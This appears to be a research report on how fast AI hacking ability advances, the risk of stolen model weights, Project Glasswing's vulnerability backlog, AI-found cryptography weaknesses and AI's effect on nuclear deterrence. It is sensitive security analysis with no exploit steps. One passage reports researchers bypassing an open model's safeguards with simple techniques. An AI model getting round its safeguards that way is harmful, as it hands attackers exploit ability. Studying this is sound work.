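The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has measured hacking ability separately. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses time horizons, here the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. To set task lengths, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each model attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones.

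In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold increase each year. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

AISI could not say by how much, because the models had reached the limits of the test. The test's longest task takes an expert twelve hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. A horizon calculated from such results could be almost any length above the longest task. When AISI removed the limit on tokens, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. AISI is building harder tests and would not say whether the two models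 were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The trend for software work in general changed much less. AISI recalculated the doubling time from METR's data at the same 80 percent success rate and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. This supports the idea that the jump was mainly in cyber skills, although two related skills from one period are a small sample.

### After Mythos Preview

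Anthropic's next gain in hacking ability was smaller. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on most cyber tests. On one set of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for Mythos Preview and 17 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

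On the general index, no model released from mid-June to mid-August beat Fable 5, while the trend line kept rising. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which initially scored 166, 3.5 points above Fable 5. The trend for September was also about 166, so this apparent jump only brought the top score up to the trend.

Claude Fable 5.2's score is harder to dismiss. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the model scored 174 on its release on 9 November. The earlier trend predicted 168, which put the model about five months ahead. The upper end of Epoch's 90% prediction interval was almost exactly 174. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable but said it was only one data point.

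Part of the six-point gap may come from changes in the scoring. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 without a new release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and in October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166. If recent models had all moved up by two or three points, the old trend line was too low for a fair comparison. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Astra's score in the same month is safer, and shows a gain of 5 points in roughly two months, when the trend would predict a little over 2. The excess equals between two and three months of progress at the trend rate, about the same as for o1 in 2024.

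Scores on a second index also rose in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, though its points are not equivalent to Epoch's. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, gained only 2 points. If capability jumped at each release, the two models should have gained similar amounts.

A model's score on an index may rise a lot without the model crossing any threshold that matters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

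### Why a new model might bring a jump

Some clustering is to be expected because a larger training run improves the base on which a company builds everything else, which can raise many skills at once. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that larger or better pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, was behind much of the new generation of models at Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared cause would also explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared within sixteen days of each other. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks the two releases among the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has seen.

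Mythos Preview improved on many tests. Without web search, it scored 56.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, compared with the previous record of 46.4 percent. Its score on a test of reading scientific figures rose from 75 to 89 percent. But it did not beat the best rival at finding obscure facts on the web, and its result for operating a computer was in line with the existing trend.

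GPT-6 Astra was uneven too. Lee gave it 170 in mathematics, a record, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A thief who wanted a model for software engineering would have done better to steal the older Anthropic model, even though Astra had the higher general score. New models often improve at many skills at once, but by different amounts, so a defender can't tell from a record index score which dangerous ability has improved.

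The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview are the best evidence that ability can rise a good deal between releases. Taking over AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps. The early checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the later one in six. On a harder network, "Cooling Tower", the early checkpoint never succeeded, and the later one did so in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain either difference on its own, but the later checkpoint also did much better on Epoch's wider set of tests. AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

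The important dates for a thief therefore come during training. Someone who copied the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview would have had a model about as good as GPT-5.5 at building exploits. If better security had delayed the theft until the final version existed, the thief would have had a considerably better hacking model, even though no model was publicly released in between.

### Models that companies hold back

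Release dates become less reliable near a threshold, because a company that finds a dangerous ability may change its schedule. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills. Dating a model by an early announcement can make it look ahead of its time, a possibility raised in *How good is Mythos?* Dating it by a late release can make it look behind, and the company's next public step then looks larger because more time has passed. At 14 points a year, delaying a launch by four months while training continues adds almost 5 points to that step.

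Public data could show jumps at thresholds even if models improved at a constant rate in training, because the company delays release when a model reaches a threshold, and the gains made during the delay then appear all at once.

Anthropic went further in November 2026. Amodei wrote in an essay that the company would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better filters against misuse. It had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as people in AI safety were increasingly criticising the company. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives the main reasons for the delay as improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights.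 He added that no incident had prompted it.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from teams that make models more capable. Gangwar (2026) describes another rule in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

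A spy can still copy a finished model during the pause on release, but the delay to pretraining means there are no new weights to steal yet. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems, the new weights will spend less time behind weak defences.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, less than the uncertainty in a single score, so the next model's score will not show whether the delay slowed Anthropic down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Neither offered evidence, and it is hard for outsiders to check when pretraining starts.

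Longer waits would be easier to detect. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the law delayed each generation by the full period, each delay would equal 2.3 to 3.5 points of progress at the present pace. Gaps between releases would then be longest where models were improving most, and analysts who ignored the waiting time would find larger steps there.

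### How to tell a threshold from a release

The most useful data would come from inside AI companies. A developer could save a dated checkpoint every week and run each one on the same unpublished tests with the same budget. If capability rises steadily through training, the jumps at release are due to the timing of releases. If it rises sharply whenever a larger training run begins to yield gains, models do improve in steps, but this would not show that the steps are related to a threshold.

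To tell a capability threshold from an effect of the training run, researchers would have to compare different companies' models at the same general score. If models below 158 on the index almost never built a working exploit for a well-defended program, and models above 162 usually did, that would be good evidence for a threshold between those scores, provided the pattern held for Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese developer regardless of their models' dates and sizes. If each company's exploit success jumped at a different score, but always when it introduced a larger model, the training run would be the better explanation.

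The Mythos Preview checkpoints would make a good first test case. If their general scores were nearly the same but only the later one could reliably build exploits, a small general improvement would have produced a large change in hacking ability. If the later checkpoint were better at everything by a similar amount, there would be less reason to suspect a threshold. Open-weight developers could help by publishing checkpoints from the middle of training for outsiders to test.

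All these tests would need tasks hard enough to distinguish between the most capable models. The newest models reached the limit of AISI's tasks just when further measurement would have been most useful, and CyberGym made two quite different models look almost equal. The tests would also need to find several thresholds, in several skills, to show a cluster. So far there is one candidate in hacking, from April 2026, and larger training runs explain it about as well as a threshold does.

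## When a stolen model could outpace software defenders

All large programs contain flaws, some of which let an outsider read data or take control of a machine. Attackers try to find and exploit these flaws before defenders repair them. A stolen model would cross a decisive threshold if it helped the thief find usable flaws in targets' software faster than the owners could remove them. Because this depends partly on how quickly the owners make repairs, the same model might do little harm to a country that repairs its software in days but great harm to one that takes a year.

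### A growing backlog

Suppose researchers with AI tools find 100 serious flaws a week in the software a country relies on. Maintainers can write fixes for 60 a week, and users take four weeks to install each fix. These numbers are invented.

| Week | Flaws found | Repairs written | Repairs installed | Flaws still open on users' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 240 | 0 | 400 |
| 8 | 800 | 480 | 240 | 560 |
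| 12 | 1,200 | 720 | 480 | 720 |

By week 12, 480 flaws have no repair, and another 240 have a repair that users haven't installed. If the maintainers then doubled their output to 120 repairs a week, new flaws would keep arriving, so the unrepaired backlog would shrink by only 20 a week and take 24 more weeks to clear.

A thief can use only some of the 720 open flaws. Suppose each flaw has a 1 percent chance of being in software that a particular power company runs, and the thief's model can build an exploit for one flaw in ten. He then has about a 51 percent chance of having at least one exploit that works against the company. If the model can build exploits for half the flaws, his chance rises to 97 percent, even though the defenders have found and repaired as many flaws as before. This assumes his copy finds the same flaws the defenders found, which is likely if they are using the same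 model.

The backlog may not grow forever, because the supply of flaws could run down. Suppose the software starts with 2,000 flaws, and researchers find 5 percent of the remaining ones each week. They find 100 in the first week, but by week 11 they find fewer than the maintainers can repair. The number awaiting repair peaks at about 200 and reaches zero in week 24. A thief who steals the model that week has fewer than 600 unrepaired flaws left to find, instead of 2,000. But if new code and better models keep supplying 100 flaws a week, a late thief has more known, unrepaired flaws to exploit than an early one would have. The delay still keeps him from using the model during those weeks, but he does no less damage per week once he has it.

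### Finding flaws and building exploits

A model that speeds up every job equally gives neither side an advantage. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write a patch and get users to install it. A stolen model is most dangerous if it speeds up the attackers' slowest job but not the defenders'.

Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview made a clearer advance in building exploits than in finding flaws. In Anthropic's own analyses, earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an exploit that let an attacker run any code they chose, but Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw.

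Epoch AI counted the software flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Extra spending may explain much of the rise, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for finding flaws, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. To separate the effect of spending from that of newer models, researchers would have to give an old and a new model the same budget and code.

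Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw is presumably easier than discovering it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had already run several AI scanners on their code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

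Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so its result may reflect that checking more than the model's ability. The result fits the version of the backlog example in which the supply of flaws runs down. Most software has been checked far less. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

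Building exploits helps defenders too. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which is probably why curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised. But an exploit only helps defenders decide which flaws to repair first, and they still have to make the repairs, whereas an attacker with a working exploit can begin the attack.

### Attacks on simulated networks

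A single exploit may get an attacker into one machine, but taking over an organisation's whole network requires many more steps. AISI tests whether AI models can do this on its two simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI estimates that human experts would need around 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of taking over the company network "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. Its early checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, and its later one in six of ten. The early checkpoint completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

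The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such systems run power plants and factories. The early checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not a test of its skill with industrial equipment. The later checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts.

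With so few attempts, these success rates are rough. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate from about 26 to 88 percent. AISI also found that models were still improving when they reached their token limit, so a thief with plenty of chips might do better than these results suggest.

A more serious limitation is that the networks had no defenders or security monitoring, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The tests are therefore good evidence about small organisations that install security updates late and do not monitor for intruders, but poor evidence about a well-guarded power company or ministry. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. If models succeed about as often on those, the case for a threshold will be much stronger.

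### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The project lets selected companies and open-source developers use Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. It keeps a public ledger of these reports.

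*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as known to maintainers but not marked as fixed. These figures come from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, a persistent critic of the project. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculated that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since 8 September and recorded only 15 more fixes, or about 1,500 findings and two fixes a week. That ratio is far worse than 100 to 60.

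The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of the findings are unchecked suggestions from a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. The ledger also leaves out most of the project. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair flaws in their own products, and these repairs never appear in the ledger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

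The ledger was also out of date. Garrity had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed repairs for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. That is more repairs than the November criticism implied, but still only about one in eight flaws nearly eight months after the project began.

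Much of the delay comes from people checking reports. Poireault reports that in October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and that it said the bottleneck was its human capacity to validate them. It then offered a scanner that sends findings directly to maintainers, which moves the checking to people who may have even less time. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 reports they published, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

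A thief would not have this bottleneck. He doesn't need to persuade a busy volunteer that a flaw is real, and if his exploit fails he can discard it and try another. He also needs flaws only in his chosen targets, while the maintainers have to deal with every report.

Defenders move faster when one organisation controls both the code and the machines that run it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of these may have been trivial, so the number is not comparable with the 629 repairs in open-source projects. Still, it suggests that better models could considerably shorten preparation time for companies that can repair their own software without waiting for others.

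### After someone writes a repair

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to a program's maintainers and publish it after a deadline, to give the maintainers time to fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for three months, because when one model can find a flaw, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

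The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from two to 1,670 in the eight weeks to 2 November, also suggests that others can find the same flaws. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix them first. Some duplicates could be single flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice. To the extent that other people found them, rediscovery helps defenders, who may fix a flaw before a thief finds it. But it also means that a stolen model could probably find thousands of flaws that maintainers know about but have not yet fixed.

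A shorter disclosure deadline is risky if maintainers can't meet it, because attackers learn about a flaw before a fix exists. Anthropic makes exceptions for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in standards that many programs share. These are some of the flaws a hostile state would most like to use.

Publishing a patch also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Google's security researchers think attackers increasingly use AI for this (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise in attacks during 2026 mainly to flaws that had a published patch, rather than to a large increase in previously unknown ones. The ratings company Moody's found that flaws attackers were exploiting typically took three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

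Attackers without access to a frontier model can already exploit software whose owners are slow to install patches, so a stolen model would help them least there. It would help them more against vulnerabilities that have no patch, because even a diligent owner has nothing to install.

### What the steady share of exploited flaws shows

The number of known software flaws has grown rapidly. VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to find flaws. However, the share of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

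Only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic had led to known attacks, compared with the six expected at the usual rate. This can be taken as a sign that defenders are coping, because attackers would probably be exploiting a growing share of flaws if AI had given them the advantage. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them.

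Public exploit code shows a similar pattern. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, 87 percent of the total for 2025. At that pace the number would rise by about 40 percent over the year, while recorded flaws more than doubled. Many supposed exploits posted online were AI-written fakes or contained no working code.

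But a steady share of a much larger total means many more exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, the number would have grown from about 670 in 2025 to 1,400 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Greig reports that Google's researchers, who use a narrower definition, found 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports Google's estimate that exploitation grew by almost 100 percent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

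The share is also a poor guide to what a thief could do, because most attackers have never had the strongest models without safeguards. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to organisations it has vetted and puts filters on the versions it sells to everyone else. A state that stole the weights could avoid both the vetting and the filters. It might use its exploits quietly against a few targets, and investigators might not discover them for years, if ever, so the theft might not affect the public figures.

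The closest thing to a test was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that can build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Researchers at Anthropic could get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). So by the autumn, attackers everywhere could run a model that builds exploits, with little to stop them.

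Blanco cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The exploited share was still about 1.4 percent in mid-November. This is evidence that such a model does not overwhelm defenders as soon as an attacker has it, although a careful intrusion can take months and investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used.

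How much an earlier theft would have mattered depends on why so little happened after GLM-5.3 appeared. Defenders had already used Mythos Preview for about five months by then. If their repairs are the reason, a state that stole Mythos Preview in April would have faced much weaker defences, and delaying the theft until July would have been well worth the effort. If attackers lacked something other than exploits, such as skilled staff or a reason to attack, the theft would have mattered less whenever it happened.

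The public ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed by 8 September, too few to explain much. Repairs by the large partners might explain more, because a single repair can reach hundreds of millions of machines. Records of failed attacks would help settle the question. If they show that attackers using GLM-5.3 kept trying flaws that Glasswing's partners had repaired since April, the head start made a difference.

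### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, AI also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Encryption relies on problems that are extremely hard to solve without the right key. A faster way to solve one of them weakens every product that depends on it, even if the programmers made no mistakes. One such discovery could be enough for an attacker, whereas the contest over software flaws involves hundreds a week. Defenders would then have to replace the affected method everywhere.

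On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models discovered the attack, which poses no practical danger at present. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, independent cryptographers noted that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

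The other findings are still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected methods or said whether the findings break or only weaken them.

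VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been discussing this work with the US government since the summer. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

### Could a thief rediscover them?

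The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. That protects the documents, but someone who stole the model's weights might use the model to find the same weaknesses again.

The public announcements would help the thief because they reveal that there are weaknesses to find, that these lie in the underlying mathematics, and that he can ignore the post-quantum standards. Two companies with different models also made discoveries of this kind at around the same time, which suggests that success did not depend on one lucky run, though nobody outside the companies knows whether they found the same weaknesses.

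The weights would not give a thief everything the companies may have used to get their results. Their researchers may have chosen promising problems, broken them into parts and recognised a useful result among many useless ones. They may also have used special software and a great deal of computing power. If the human contribution was large, a thief without good cryptographers might search for years for a useful result.

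An example with invented numbers shows how much hints and computing power could matter. Suppose one serious attempt in a thousand finds the weakness, and the developer can make 1,000 attempts a month, which gives it a 63 percent chance of success in the first month. A thief with a tenth of the computing power makes 100 attempts a month and has a less than 10 percent chance in the first month, rising to 70 percent after a year. If the public hints improve the thief's odds to one in a hundred per attempt, they fully offset the disadvantage in computing power, and the thief also has a 63 percent chance in the first month.

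The companies could measure this directly by giving the model to skilled cryptographers who know only what is public, limiting them to a fraction of the original computing power, and seeing how long they take to reproduce the findings. If the team succeeded within weeks, protecting the findings but not the weights would achieve very little.

A pause in cryptography research would not remove a model's ability to attack encryption. A model that is very good at mathematics could do so even if the company had never asked it to, and the company would then not know what a thief had gained. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company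 that sells encryption products. The strongest reason for a pause is that it limits how many finished results and specialised tools a thief could take along with the weights and use without having to rediscover them.

### How long the replacement takes

Post-quantum standards have existed since 2024, so nearly all the preparation time goes into installing them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but most organisations will take longer. The US government has brought its deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google's is 2029, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Some equipment has built-in cryptography that can't be changed, so its owners would have to replace the equipment.

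Defenders who need three or more years to prepare are unlikely to be ready before a rival makes the same discovery independently, so delaying a theft by three months spares them at most three months of an exposure that may last for years. Because of the secrecy since the summer, organisations that might have started replacing their encryption in July also had no warning until December, although an earlier warning would have told rivals sooner that there was something to look for.

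Replacing the encryption does not protect messages that someone has already copied. According to Sabin, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock it later. If a stolen model eventually helps a state read messages from 2026, delaying the theft by three months may only delay the reading by three months. That could protect a military operation planned for the spring, but it would do little for a spy whose identity has to stay secret for thirty years.

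## Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and how fast

A nuclear-armed country can deter a much stronger opponent as long as it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still destroy some of that opponent's cities after absorbing a first attack. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States faces firm limits on what it can make Russia do. A state would escape those limits if it could destroy its rival's weapons first, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also wrote about this in Foreign Affairs in 2025, doubt that AI will make any of these possible soon, but they think governments should prepare in case they are wrong.

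### How much an attacker has to get right

Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, five still get through. The chance that none gets through is 0.95^100, or less than 1 percent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
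| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker can combine methods. Destroying 95 percent of the warheads on the ground and shooting down 80 percent of the rest leaves each warhead with a 1 percent chance of getting through, as in the third row.

The table treats each warhead's survival as independent, but many warheads share a hiding place. If the 100 warheads are spread evenly across five submarines and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, he has a 77 percent chance of destroying them all and a 23 percent chance of facing at least 20 surviving warheads. His attacks also depend on the same sensors and software. If there is a one in ten chance that the defender has found a way to fool them, he can't be more than 90 percent confident of success, however well they performed in trials. He also can't rehearse the real attack. Lalwani asks 80,000 Hours' listeners to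 imagine telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and to consider whether he would believe it and start a nuclear war on that basis.

Strategists disagree about whether five warheads are enough to deter. The classic academic view, mutual assured destruction, is that they are, because no political aim is worth several cities. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy calls this a political question that technology cannot settle. The answer affects how sharp the threshold is. If a handful of warheads deters as well as a hundred, an attacker gains almost nothing by improving from 50 to 95 percent, and nearly all the gain comes from the last few points. If leaders would take more risks when they expected to lose fewer cities, deterrence weakens gradually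 as the attacker improves.

### Silos and the new era of counterforce

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that counterforce is becoming easier. Countries protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, and having many of them. Lieber and Press think computers have made hardening largely ineffective and are now making hidden weapons easier to find, while arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer targets.

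The Belfer Center summary *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If one warhead were fired at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. Two warheads per silo at the 2017 rate would leave about two, if their failures were unrelated. Engineers achieved this improvement without frontier AI models, so AI might mainly add the ability to find weapons that are not in silos.

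Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for extending their argument to America's missile submarines. They are right about that gap, but Lieber and Press thought rich countries could keep their forces safe at considerable cost, while weaker countries would struggle to do so. A thief of AI model weights would therefore find it much easier to disarm North Korea than the United States.

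### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that two of them sometimes collide. American submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and a single submarine that escapes may carry dozens of warheads.

AI could help find submarines by picking their faint sounds out of the background noise, and by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of their wakes. But sensors still have to be in the right places. As an invented example, suppose an underwater drone can detect a submarine five kilometres away, and the submarine could be anywhere in 30 million square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 380,000 drones, or about 95,000 if better software doubled the range. Even a large improvement in detection may therefore not be enough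 in the open ocean.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the obstacle to tracking submarines is cost, and that a country with a large lead in AI could make satellites and drones cheaply enough to watch the oceans almost continuously. Radar satellites would look for wakes, lasers would detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and drones would follow any submarine detected.

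Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks physics is the obstacle to detecting missile submarines (SSBNs). In the talk *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors would not overcome the present limits on detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, looked promising, and the published results suggested gradual improvement. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

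Sanchez's assessment is stronger on present sensors because he estimated what each one can physically detect, whereas Pimpale argues mostly from falling costs. It is less useful for judging the effect of an AI system that could do decades of physics research in a few years. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) also looks ahead to the 2050s, and according to its subtitle, the task of evading detection "may be insuperable" for submarines. Its forecast depends on a combination of future technologies that is hard to rule out or plan around.

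Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new sensors to protect submarines sooner than they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain equipment more easily in its own waters. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in defended areas near home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines endanger anyone hunting them. They can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The number of US attack submarines, which would do the hunting, fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

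Lieber and Press report that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine then at sea. The Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet Union adapted slowly but thinks the Americans were never able to destroy its whole arsenal at once. China might find it harder to trail American submarines, which reach deep water directly from both coasts. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer Chinese network from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. A better AI model could make that network more useful but would not extend its coverage to the Atlantic.

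### Tracking mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews drive them at night or under cloud, and park them in tunnels or beneath netting. The United States, Britain and France have no such trucks, so a thief preparing to attack the United States would gain nothing from being able to find them.

AI is better suited to this search than to the search for submarines, because satellites and aircraft already collect more images and signals than human analysts can study. Imaging satellites have also become much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares a French satellite of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million, with a modern one that has twenty times finer resolution and costs less than $5 million. The company Planet had 21 of the modern satellites, which could photograph a given place about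 six times a day, and planned to have up to 30.

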